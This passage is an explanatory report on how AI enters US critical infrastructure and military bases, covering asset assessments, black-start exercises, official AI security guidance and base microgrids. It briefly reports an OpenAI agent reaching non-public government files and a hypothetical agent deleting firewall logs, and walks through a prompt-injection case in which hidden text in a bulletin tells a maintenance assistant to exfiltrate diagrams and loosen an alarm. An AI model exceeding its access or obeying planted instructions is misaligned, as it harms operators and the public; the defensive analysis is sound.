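About 98% of the electricity the Pentagon uses comes from outside its bases, an official told Congress, according to the Center for Climate & Security (2026). Yet the Department of Defense advises commands not to list commercial power, water or communications as critical assets, because it has little power to reduce risks at companies it does not own. Commands record these services as vulnerabilities of whatever depends on them, and the only commercial assets they list as critical are stand-alone ones, such as a port or bridge. But if 12 bases depend on one software company, their records may show 12 small weaknesses rather than one large one. The Pentagon's analysts who study such connections can find this one only if somebody has recorded the company's name.

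Here is how an invented deployment might lead to an AI system:

| Step | Example | Where AI might be |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Send an armoured brigade overseas | Planning software |
| Task | Load the tanks onto trains within two days | Train scheduling |
| Asset | The base's rail yard | Equipment monitoring |
| Supporting service | Electricity from the local utility | Demand forecasts |
| The utility's supplier | Network-management software | A model inside the product |
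| That company's supplier | A cloud service | The computers that run the model |

The military can inspect its own rail yard, but it has to ask others about the dependencies in the last three rows of the table. The U.S. Air Force requires an inventory of the hardware and software behind its strategic missions "to at least the device level", and gives a Siemens controller as an example. But an inventory at that level can include the controller without recording that its newest version contains AI.

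The long gaps between assessments make this worse. Teams assess the most important sites every three years, Tier 1 sites every five, and some Tier 2 assets only every seven. A vendor can add a language model in a routine update a month after the visit. Bases also assess themselves every year, but they may not know what the update contained. AI tools that employees use without permission, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI", may not appear in any record.

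Secrecy also makes dependencies harder to assess. The Pentagon shares information about critical commercial assets with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but it needs written approval to release its full list of critical assets outside the Defense Department. A utility may therefore not know which of its substations supports an important mission, and so have no particular reason to be more careful about the software it installs there. AI companies are also poorly mapped. ARI points out that AI is not a designated critical sector, so it lacks the asset mapping that comes with that status.

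### Turning off a base's power

Written assessments depend on people knowing how their own buildings work. To test this, the military disconnects whole bases from the commercial grid in exercises called black starts. MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, has run these exercises at 33 installations since 2018. The exercises last up to 15 hours. Engineers spend months planning a safe disconnection, but most people on the base get little warning.

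The exercises have found many ordinary faults:

- Old backup batteries failed before the generators took over, and a room of communications equipment went down.
- Some generators broke down or ran out of fuel, and others powered less of the building than its staff had assumed.
- Emergency circuits often left out air conditioning, so rooms full of computers overheated and shut down.
- In one hangar, a drop in water pressure at the moment a switch reset set off the fire-suppression system and filled the hangar with foam.

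Routine tests had missed some of these problems. At some Army installations, staff ran the generators for a few minutes each month without disconnecting the building from the grid (Gest, 2025, *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*). This shows that the engine starts, but not which rooms it powers. During exercises, drinking water also ran out, sewage overflowed, and soldiers left work because the childcare centre had closed.

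The overheating matters for AI in particular. A base might run a model on its own servers to avoid depending on a distant data centre, but those servers give off a lot of heat and will not run for long without cooling.

Each military department must now hold at least five exercises a year through 2032. The published accounts describe what went wrong but not how often. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Identifying gaps between requirements and capabilities* says only that an outage may severely degrade many operations. It is also unclear how reliably bases fix the problems they find. The DoD Office of Inspector General began examining this for bases in the Indo-Pacific in September 2025 (*Evaluation of the DoD's Black Start Exercises*, 2025).

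The exercises are also easier than a real attack in some ways. The surrounding town still has power, fuel trucks can still fill up, and the utility can reconnect the base if something dangerous happens. Some exercises add a scripted cyberattack on control systems. A base could test its dependence on AI similarly, by blocking an AI service for a day and recording which work stops.

### Testing AI agents before they touch equipment

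Testers can check whether an AI agent obeys false instructions without putting a live substation at risk. They connect the agent to simulated equipment, give it the tools it would have at work, plant misleading text or false readings, and record whether it breaks a safety limit. The US Department of Energy's testbed is one such test environment, and the simulated power networks and nuclear control room described earlier are research versions.

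The grid experiments showed that a good result depends heavily on what the testers let the attacker change, so a utility should ask about that before looking at the score.

Thapa and colleagues describe a wider mismatch between research and real operations. Researchers often assume they can see inside the model and test it offline against an attacker with known limits. But a power company may have to use a vendor's model that it cannot inspect, connect it to old equipment and keep the service running throughout. They propose judging systems on five criteria: resistance to attack, supply-chain security, whether people can understand the output, the time from detecting a problem to containing it, and readiness to respond to incidents. A simulation can measure resistance to attack fairly well, but measuring the time to containment properly requires the real operators working a normal shift with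 their usual alarms.

### What the civilian assessments left out

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency. CISA, which is part of DHS, coordinates them. In October 2023 an executive order gave the lead agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections.

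The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the assessments against six basic risk assessment activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the results without naming sectors because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it, out of 17 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | Two were incomplete, for example on sources |
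| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify possible risks | 0 | Only one gave any likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify remedies | 16 | One did not cover them |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

The agencies had therefore listed uses of AI and possible ways to protect it, but had no sound basis for deciding what to protect first. They attributed this to the short deadline and the lack of data about a fast-changing technology. The DHS template also contributed to the problem because it did not include likelihood or the level of risk.

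The agencies' defence is partly convincing, because they had few attacks on AI in infrastructure to calculate a rate from. But a rough ranking would still have helped. An agency can judge that an attack on a chatbot with public access is more likely than one on an isolated controller, even if it cannot give a percentage for either.

CISA issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to link remedies to particular uses of AI, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. Before that date, an executive order started a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS says work on the sector assessments cannot continue until the review ends. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected by 31 March 2027, two years late. The audited assessments date from January 2024, before most US hospitals used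 generative AI.

In September 2026 CISA ended six kinds of free assessment for operators, including one on dependence on outside suppliers. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) links the decision to budget cuts and a shrinking workforce. CISA itself said it wanted to reduce redundancy, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. It now refers organisations to its general cybersecurity goals. Critics worry that small operators will struggle to find comparable advice. A small water company, for example, probably can't pay a consultant to trace its suppliers as a large utility can.

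### Two safeguards that fail together

An assessor also has to judge how much protection a second safeguard adds. Suppose a utility has two checks on a dangerous action, and each wrongly approves it 5% of the time. If the checks fail independently, both wrongly approve it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

Suppose that a fifth of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a false reading that both use. This shared cause occurs in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of cases. Each check also fails separately in another 4% of cases, and both do so at once in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases. Both checks therefore fail together in about 1.16% of cases, or one in 86. That is more than four times as often as before, even though each check is just as reliable.

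| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both checks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| A tenth | 0.70% |
| A fifth | 1.16% |
| Half | 2.56% |
| All | 5% |

Adding a third check hardly helps if the same cause can make it fail too. If a fifth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, all three would still fail together about 1.01% of the time. A third check that fails 5% of the time but is fully independent of the others would reduce that to about 0.06%.

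Using one AI model for both checks raises the shared fraction, because an input that misleads the first copy will often mislead the second. Two different models can also fail together if developers trained them on the same poisoned text or if both read the same false data, as in Xia's study.

An assessor can estimate the shared fraction by giving both checks the same 1,000 dangerous cases. If each check fails on 50 cases and the failures are independent, both should fail on the same case about two or three times. Twelve joint failures would suggest that about a fifth of each check's failures share a cause. This estimate applies only to the kinds of cases tested. A deliberate attacker will look for inputs that defeat both checks, so during an attack the shared fraction could be close to one, and the 5% failure rate for each check may no longer apply either.

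### Estimating the harm from attacks with AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify a related risk, that of attacks using AI. In one of its nine scenarios, attackers at the fourth of five capability levels disrupt infrastructure. The levels range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

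Each scenario multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An invented electricity example shows how this works. If ten groups each attack utilities twice a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and a success costs $50 million, the expected damage is

10 × 2 × 0.01 × $50 million = $10 million a year

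If AI increased each of the four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Several modest increases can therefore combine into a large one. The damage also varies widely from year to year, which the average doesn't show. Before the increase, the example has one successful attack every five years and no damage in most years.

Murray and colleagues first used past cases and threat reports to estimate each factor for attacks made without significant help from AI. They then divided each attack into steps and asked how a model's score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, would change the estimates. Nine experts did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the team used language models in place of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A computer then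 drew many random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible harm.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the estimated harm, though no single factor explained the increase in all seven. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the humans did. The calculation also assumes that benchmark scores are a good guide to what attackers can do in practice. Once models solve every task in a benchmark, the score can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is.

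The method is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions. Two experts who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about the damage.

However, the model does not cover attacks on AI, so it cannot estimate how often someone will poison a utility's forecasting model or mislead a hospital's AI agent. It also measures harm in money, but a brigade commander needs to know the delay in days. A cheap failure at a rail yard could matter more to the mission than an expensive one at a shopping centre.

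### What nobody can estimate yet

There are no good public figures on compromised AI systems, the service failures they cause, or the military tasks those failures delay.

The lack of known cases is limited evidence that the risk is low. If 1,000 utilities each used an AI system for a year without a successful attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per utility per year, or about three attacks a year across the group. That limit assumes that utilities notice and report every attack. It also assumes that next year will be like this one, which is doubtful if states are saving their access for a war.

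The first two links would be easier to assess if incident reports recorded whether AI was involved and included attacks that failed. Lists of the models and data inside each product, which Thapa and colleagues recommend, would also help. Suppliers could publish how often their safeguards fail on the same cases.

To estimate the military delay, an assessor needs to know how long a mission can continue without a service and how long repairs would take. The U.S. Air Force already asks for both when one of its commands nominates a critical asset on its own initiative. If a port can work normally for two days without its scheduling model and the supplier needs five days to restore it, the port loses up to three days. A deployment plan with four spare days can absorb that loss if the backlog is small. The port and its supplier can best estimate the first two figures, but only the military knows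 how many spare days the plan has, and it has good reason to keep that secret.

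## How can AI used in essential services be secured?

Operators can limit the damage an attack on their AI would do even if they cannot estimate how likely an attack is. For industrial equipment, the main official advice is the guidance published in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA. It is voluntary and covers only operational technology, so it applies to a hospital's ventilation system but not to a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

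The guidance's four principles are that operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether it belongs in their control systems, set rules and tests for it, and keep people and failsafe mechanisms ready to take over. Few engineers would disagree with them, but the measures listed under each are more specific, and some would take a lot of work.

### The measures in the 2025 guidance

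CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they buy AI. In their example, a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures first sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. If an ordinary vibration alarm would achieve most of that, adding AI would give attackers a new target for little gain.

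If the company goes ahead, it has to get readings to the model. The agencies prefer that the control network push copies of the data to a separate AI system, through a one-way transfer and a staging area that staff audit. Giving the AI system an account on the control network would be easier, but anyone who took over the AI would also get the account. With the one-way transfer, an attacker who corrupts the model can still make it give bad advice, but cannot use it to send commands to the generator.

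Sending data one way, from the equipment to the AI, has two limits. A model that adjusts equipment by itself must send commands back, so one-way transfer suits only AI that gives advice. The copied data also need protection, because an attacker who steals them can plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

Where AI controls equipment, the agencies advise operators to "limit" control without a person involved. They do not rule it out, presumably because some controllers have to act faster than a person could approve. In those cases, engineers can set safety thresholds beforehand, check the AI's decisions against readings from other sensors, and define which changes must wait for a person's approval.

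Much of the remaining advice concerns contracts. Vendors should disclose which AI features and software components a product contains and where the model runs. They should also warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should have the right to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Switching the AI off is of little use if the rest of the product stops working or staff have forgotten how to do the job without it.

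Disclosure at the time of purchase is not enough, because vendors keep changing their products. A new model can change how a tool behaves without altering the utility's recorded configuration, according to *AI Change Management for Utilities* by Ampyx Cyber, a grid security consultancy. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists changes that should reopen an earlier approval, including a new model version, wider permissions and any change to the points where a person has to approve an action.

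### Should a language model make safety decisions?

According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible answers. Developers also usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can get different answers.

Models have improved since then. In Xia's grid experiment, Claude models received 174 unsafe requests while under attack and never made a decision that broke the voltage limit. But even if every future case resembled those tests, zero failures in 174 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%. Engineers commonly require a safety function to have a failure rate below one in 100 or one in 1,000 when it has to act. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and an attacker would then look for a case the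 tests had missed. The agencies' advice therefore still seems right, although a model could reasonably provide an extra warning alongside a conventional safety system.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow the advice. In October 2026 FERC published lessons from its audits of several grid companies, which Patrick Miller, the consultant who testified about Volt Typhoon, summarises in Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards. FERC's examples of such tools were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies generally controlled their AI tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access.

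Nothing in these findings suggests that a language model was making safety decisions. But the auditors checked who and what had access, which doesn't show how staff use the model's answers. If an engineer asks Copilot whether it is safe to re-energise a line and then re-energises it, a language model has influenced a safety decision without any change in permissions.

State regulators are only starting to ask how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI, the level of human oversight and how they can override the AI, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. A member of the regulator's staff called the exercise "step zero". The reports were due on 16 November.

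*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026), guidance from agencies in five countries, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". Some organisations therefore seem to have gone beyond low-risk tasks already.

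### Matching the defence to the attack

No single measure works against every attack on AI, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

The usual advice for defending against data poisoning is to track provenance by recording where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. A utility that trains a forecasting model on its own meter readings can do this fairly well. If it later discovers a false batch, it can use the record to identify which models to retrain. CISA and its partners recommend keeping training data under the operator's control, but give no test results showing how much poisoning this would prevent. Provenance records also don't show whether a reading is accurate, so they wouldn't reveal false readings from a hacked meter. A hospital that buys a finished language model usually can't inspect the training text, so it would do better to check the model's output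 against a database of medical relationships. This method caught most of the harmful content in the simulation described earlier.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect input controls, such as filters, to solve prompt injection only partly. Limiting a model's permissions reduces what an attacker gains by fooling it, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool. The best evidence for such limits comes from simulated grids, where checks outside the language model blocked harmful actions even when attackers controlled everything the model read.

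However, permissions tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs record this as normal activity by a trusted agent.

An agent can also go further than its owner intended even when no one attacks it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during an internal test gained access to non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal. Ampyx Cyber notes that OpenAI learned of this only about eight weeks later. A utility running a vendor's agent will usually know less about it than the developer does, so it can't count on noticing sooner.

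In the May 2026 guidance, the agencies suggest having several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person only when the stakes are high. Relying on several agents looks doubtful because, as the medical experiments showed, agents that all read the same false note tend to make the same mistake. The approving agents would each need different information.

Separate measurements are the best-tested defence against false data. In Xia's simulation, readings from independent meters cut the share of unsafe requests that were approved from 95% to 3.1%, or to 20% when the attacker adapted. CISA and its partners similarly suggest that staff check an AI's output against another sensor, or even by listening to the machine. The second measurement has to arrive by a different route, because otherwise one break-in can falsify both.

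Vendors can sign their software to help protect customers against supply-chain compromise. The vendor uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file, and the customer's computer checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes the file after the vendor signs it, the check fails. This reliably detects tampering on the way to the customer, but not tampering at the vendor. It would not have stopped the altered Amazon coding assistant, because the malicious instructions were already in the official release. A signature also does not reveal a backdoor that was in the model from the start. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the customer has no model file to check.

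### A maintenance assistant reads a bad document

Suppose a utility has an AI assistant that reads manuals and drafts work orders. A technician asks it to prepare next month's work on a cooling pump, using the manufacturer's latest bulletin. An attacker has broken into the manufacturer's email and added hidden text to the bulletin, instructing the assistant to send the site's network diagrams to an outside address and to raise the threshold for the pump's vibration alarm. The attacker also wrote in the hidden text that the manufacturer now recommends inspecting the bearings a year later than before.

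| Layer | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved sources | Documents from unknown senders | This bulletin, which came from a real supplier's account |
| Prompt-injection filter | The two commands, if it recognises them | The false inspection date, which looks like ordinary technical advice |
| Limited permissions | The theft, because the assistant cannot open the diagrams or email outsiders | A draft work order with the wrong date |
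| One-way data transfer | The change to the alarm, because the assistant has no route into the control network | The same draft |
| Comparison with maintenance rules and a separate vibration sensor | A delay that breaks the rules or ignores a worn bearing | A delay that the rules allow, if the pump still seems healthy |
| Technician's approval | The delay, if the technician calls the manufacturer | The delay, if the technician approves it out of habit |
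| Fixed protection on the pump | Serious damage, by stopping the pump when it vibrates too much | The loss of the pump until someone repairs it |

Even if the filter missed everything, the two most alarming requests would fail because the assistant lacks the access to carry them out. The false date gets furthest because writing dates in work orders is part of the assistant's job. A technician who has approved a hundred good drafts may not read the next one closely, a risk that also applies to doctors who use AI. But a late inspection usually takes months to cause harm, so the utility has time to find the mistake.

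Investigating a false bulletin depends on good records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of an AI agent that installs security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The utility should therefore keep its assistant's logs where the assistant cannot alter them. Once someone discovers the false bulletin, staff can use the logs to find which other work orders relied on it. Managers can switch the assistant off while staff check those orders.

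The protection would be much weaker if the utility let the assistant issue work orders itself to save time. A technician would no longer check the orders, so a delay that broke no rule would take effect.

### Can small utilities and hospitals afford this?

The full set of measures requires a separate test system, regular simulated attacks, detailed logs, trained staff and someone to negotiate with vendors. A water company with three employees cannot assign people to each of these as a large utility can, and it has little power to change a vendor's standard contract. Small hospitals have the same difficulty, because their AI often comes built into the records system and the supplier decides which settings they can change.

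A country also cannot accept weak security at small sites. FERC approved a new standard for low-impact grid facilities because a coordinated attack on many of them could have a much greater effect than an attack on one.

Human review takes time, even in a large organisation. If an AI assistant produces 200 drafts a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes ten hours, more than one person's shift. If only ten of the drafts would change anything important, checking those takes half an hour. Requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences therefore saves most of that time, and reviewers may also pay more attention to ten drafts than to 200. But ordinary software with fixed rules should select the drafts that need review. If the AI selects them, an attacker can instruct it to label a dangerous change as routine.

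AI also helps defenders. Crichton and colleagues expected it to give operators better tools for detecting and responding to attacks. It could be particularly useful against groups like Volt Typhoon, which leave little malware for an ordinary scanner to find. A model trained on the network's normal activity might flag an engineer's account that is active at an odd hour.

Real intrusions are rare, so even an accurate detection tool can produce mostly false alarms. If a tool examines 100,000 events a day and wrongly flags only 0.1% of them, it raises 100 false alarms a day, while a small utility might face one serious intrusion a year. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false alarms with real events, and warn that false alarms distract staff and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. Such a tool saves work only if someone has time to investigate its warnings, so small operators would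 probably need to share a monitoring service.

AI is also very good at finding software flaws, but people still have to check and fix them. ARI notes that Anthropic had professional security contractors check every flaw that Claude Mythos Preview reported. The software's maker then has to write a patch, and a power plant may have to wait for its next planned outage to install it. Flaw-finding AI therefore helps a small utility mainly through its suppliers, if they use it to fix products before selling them. Attackers can use similar tools on old, unpatched equipment.

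Using AI in defence has strong support, but its net effect on small operators has rarely been measured. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and security. One of its three groups of recommendations aims to make AI defences possible in operational technology. The coalition also wants better funding for operators with few resources, as The IT Nerd (2026) notes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. These informed opinions don't show how many intrusions such tools would stop at a small water company.

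Outside help may be limited for now. CISA's free assessments have been cut back. Its October 2026 strategic plan promises guidance on dependence on suppliers but mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

Suppliers could do much of the work of securing AI by selling products with narrow permissions, signed updates and AI features switched off. Each customer would no longer have to set up these protections separately, but a supplier's mistake in the settings would affect all of its customers. Pendleton and colleagues argue for building in such safeguards now, before changes become too expensive. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and are still struggling with its security problems.

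A very small operator would probably make the best use of its limited money by keeping AI out of its control network, taking its controllers off the public internet and replacing their default passwords. The last two steps would have protected most of the water utilities attacked in the summer of 2026, whether or not the attackers used AI.

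## How can bases and services keep working when systems fail?

Even well-protected AI will sometimes fail, and its owner may have to switch it off while staff investigate an attack. People or older software then have to do its work. A military base also needs its own electricity during a long blackout, and in September 2026 the Pentagon promised that every major base in the United States would have it.

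### Going back to older methods

If a utility stops trusting its demand forecasting model, the easiest substitute is a simpler program. Tomorrow's demand will probably be close to today's, so the program can start from today's demand and adjust for the weather and the day of the week. This forecast is less accurate, so the control room has to keep more generation in reserve, which costs money but keeps the power on. The utility needs to have the simpler program installed already and to give it data that the attacker can't also change.

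Manual control is slower and takes more people. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies had to keep operating parts of their networks by hand for months after the power returned. They still had crews who knew the equipment. If a utility has 30 substations to visit and each visit takes an hour, including the drive, fifteen crews can finish in two hours, but three crews need ten.

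Staff also need up-to-date paper diagrams, radios that work without the public telephone network, and a rule about who may switch the AI off. A night-shift supervisor who has to ask permission first will probably wait to see whether the problem goes away.

Staff also need recent practice working without AI, because skills can fade when AI does the work. The clearest measurement of this comes from a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so different patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

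Grid operators presumably lose practice in a similar way. A utility can limit this by having each operator occasionally work a shift without the AI, on a simulator or on a quiet day. These shifts refresh the skills of people who once knew the job. A planner who joined after the AI arrived has to learn those skills from scratch, and must do so while the utility still employs someone who can teach them.

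### When a hospital goes back to paper

Hospitals have downtime procedures for when their record systems fail. Staff write notes and drug orders on printed forms, report laboratory results by telephone, and look up older information in a read-only copy of the records on a separate computer. When the system returns, they type everything in.

This works best for a few hours, but a disruption can last much longer, and the one in San Diego lasted a month. Patients in US hospitals stay five or six days on average, so after a week most people on the wards will have arrived after the read-only copy was last updated. Paper forms also accumulate, and if 300 patients each generate ten a day, a month of downtime leaves 90,000 to enter.

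A hospital working with paper records can treat fewer people, so it has to decide in advance which services to stop. The London hospitals in 2024 and the military pharmacies that relied on Change Healthcare had working manual methods, but these were too slow to serve everyone.

Downtime plans should cover AI separately because it can stop while the records keep working. Doctors will notice at once if a note-writing tool fails. But if a model that warns nurses about deteriorating patients fails, the ward gets no warnings, and nurses could take that to mean their patients are stable. The plan must therefore specify how nurses will learn that the model is off and how often they should check patients until it is back.

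### Running a base as an island

Islanding means running a local electricity network while it is disconnected from the main grid. A base that can island has a microgrid with its own generators, a controller that balances supply and demand, and usually batteries.

When the outside power supply fails, a switch disconnects the base from the grid so that the base doesn't feed power into dead lines. A battery can take over within a fraction of a second, while diesel generators need several seconds or more to start. If there isn't enough power for every building, the controller disconnects the less important ones. Before reconnecting, the base has to match its voltage and timing to the grid's, because connecting when they don't match can damage equipment.

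| Source | Main job | How long it can carry a base |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Covers the first moments and sudden changes in demand | Usually hours |
| Diesel generators | Carry essential buildings | Days on a typical tank, longer with deliveries |
| Solar panels | Save fuel and recharge the battery | Indefinitely, but only in daylight |
| Small reactor | Supplies steady power around the clock | Years between refuellings, if it works as designed |

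A hypothetical base whose essential buildings need 10 megawatts could run them for four hours on a 40-megawatt-hour battery. Diesel generators would burn roughly 65,000 litres a day, so 90 days would take about 5.8 million litres, or nearly 200 road tankers. Such generators typically need an oil change every few hundred hours, and 90 days is 2,160 hours, so the base needs spare generators to use during maintenance.

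An 8-megawatt reactor would cut the diesel needed for 90 days to about 1.2 million litres. If the base stored only that much and the reactor then stopped, the fuel would last 18 days. How much diesel to keep therefore depends on how reliable planners expect the reactor to be.

The Army's reactor programme, Janus, dates from October 2025. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies to build reactors at five bases, under agreements worth up to $2.2 billion (Sampson, 2026, *US Army taps 5 firms to build on-base microreactors*). The Army wants the first reactor running by September 2028 and plans to have more than 20 eventually (Skinner, 2026, *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages*).

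The reactors' main advantage over diesel generators is that they should need no regular fuel deliveries. But making their fuel requires enriched uranium, and *Army selects 5 companies to build nuclear microreactors on bases* (Novelly, 2026) reports a shortage of enrichment. Ordinary nuclear power stations also usually shut down when they lose their grid connection, and a base reactor that did the same could not supply power during the outages the Army is buying it for.

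### The FORTRESS programme

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS (Federal Operations for Resilience, Troop Resources, Energy, Supply, and Survivability) on 30 September 2026. In a speech, he pledged that every major US base would generate its own power, so that if an adversary took down the grid, "our bases stay lit". His memo set out five pillars: energy independence, supply chains and the defence industry, a strategic reserve, protection of bases against physical and cyber attack, and resilience in space and the radio spectrum. It gave officials 30 days to set up an office, according to Cook (2026), in *What is FORTRESS?*

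*Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office* (Vincent, 2026) describes a follow-up memo of 6 October that DefenseScoop obtained. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, used the memo to name Matt O'Malley interim director of the office and to tell eight senior officials to appoint representatives by the next day. The office would concentrate on "selective implementation efforts", which sounds more modest than Hegseth's speech.

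The best-known part of the plan, the 90-day requirement, comes from internal planning documents cited on 25 October in Fox News' *Pentagon's FORTRESS initiative preps US bases for 90-day survival*. *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026) explains that the requirement is still in development. Every major base in the continental United States would have to sustain essential operations for at least 90 days without outside help. This goes beyond Hegseth's pledge because it covers water, fuel and communications as well as electricity. Cook's article first attributes the 90 days to Hegseth's memo but later credits Fox's report.

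The documents also call for reserves of munitions, spare parts and medical supplies, and for at least two qualified sources of whatever the military depends on most. If the Pentagon applied the two-source rule to software, it might need a second supplier for some of its AI.

The Pentagon has published no timetable or cost estimate. On 20 October a senior defence official told reporters that staff were still assessing the needs of roughly 500 bases and that fully meeting the goal could take decades. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* put the cost at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, according to Lin.

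The reactor awards, which average up to $440 million per base, provide a rough check on the magazine's range. At that price, reactors for all 500 bases would cost about $220 billion. Later reactors may be cheaper, and many small bases wouldn't need one, but the higher end of the range is not absurd. Even if the Army builds 20 reactors, each at a different base, they will serve only 4% of the 500.

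Officials hope that companies will pay for part of the work. Dale Marks, the assistant secretary responsible for bases and energy, said he didn't want to return to Congress "with my hand out", according to Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense reports Pentagon weighs new mega-base, private funding for homeland hardening* (2026). Companies would presumably be most willing to invest at bases where they can also sell power to other customers, and those may not be the bases that most need protection. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects all seven of the Pentagon initiatives he reviews to take a long time.

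### What a powered base still needs

Even with uninterrupted electricity and ninety days of supplies, a base depends on people and services outside it. Many of its workers live in the surrounding town, where a long blackout would close schools and petrol stations, which can leave the base short of staff. Equipment for a war overseas has to travel by rail and through a port, and wounded troops may need civilian hospitals.

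The microgrid can also depend on AI, since its controller may use a model to forecast demand and sunshine and decide when to charge the battery. If an attacker corrupted the forecast, the controller might run the battery down just before a blackout, leaving no power for the seconds until the generators start. Some controllers may also rely on weather data or cloud services that fail in the same emergency. In the memo, Duffey asks for "zero-trust" industrial controls, which check every request even if it comes from inside the network. These checks help against intruders but don't correct a false forecast. A fixed minimum charge that the AI cannot override would be a simple protection, as would a way to start the generators by hand.

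Bases and local agencies also have to know whom to call. *New guide lays out how Army installations can coordinate with local agencies* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army issued a handbook in November 2026, after its second summit on critical infrastructure, on how bases can coordinate with these agencies before a disaster. The handbook meets a need, because the Jack Voltaic exercise found in 2020 that nobody had practised the policy for military help to cities. It won't be enough unless the base and the city rehearse it together, ideally without using telephones.

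### Bases or the civilian grid?

Money spent on a base's reactor cannot also go to the grid outside, which supplies the railway, the port and the hospital as well. As an invented example to compare the two choices, suppose that during an attack a base, a railway and a port each have a 90% chance of keeping their power, independently of each other. A command centre needs power only at the base, while a deployment needs it at all three.

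| Spending | Command centre can work | Deployment can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 73% |
| Perfect power for the base | 100% | 81% |
| A better grid, with a 95% chance for each | 95% | 86% |

If all three would lose power for the same reason, perfect power at the base doesn't improve the deployment's chances at all.

The best argument for starting with the bases is that the military owns them and can decide which buildings matter, whereas the grid belongs to many companies under state and federal regulators. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, found that state policymakers treat bases as ordinary electricity customers, and that bases struggle to explain their needs in a form states can act on. States also have other priorities to balance. A grid attack may cut power for longer than a base's diesel lasts. Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that recovery from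 a cyberattack on the grid or nearby pipelines could take weeks or longer, and that an adversary might wait to attack until a base was already recovering from a storm.

A base with its own microgrid can also help its neighbours. In August 2020, the San Diego utility asked a Marine Corps air station to run partly on its microgrid, which freed enough power for about 2,000 homes, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

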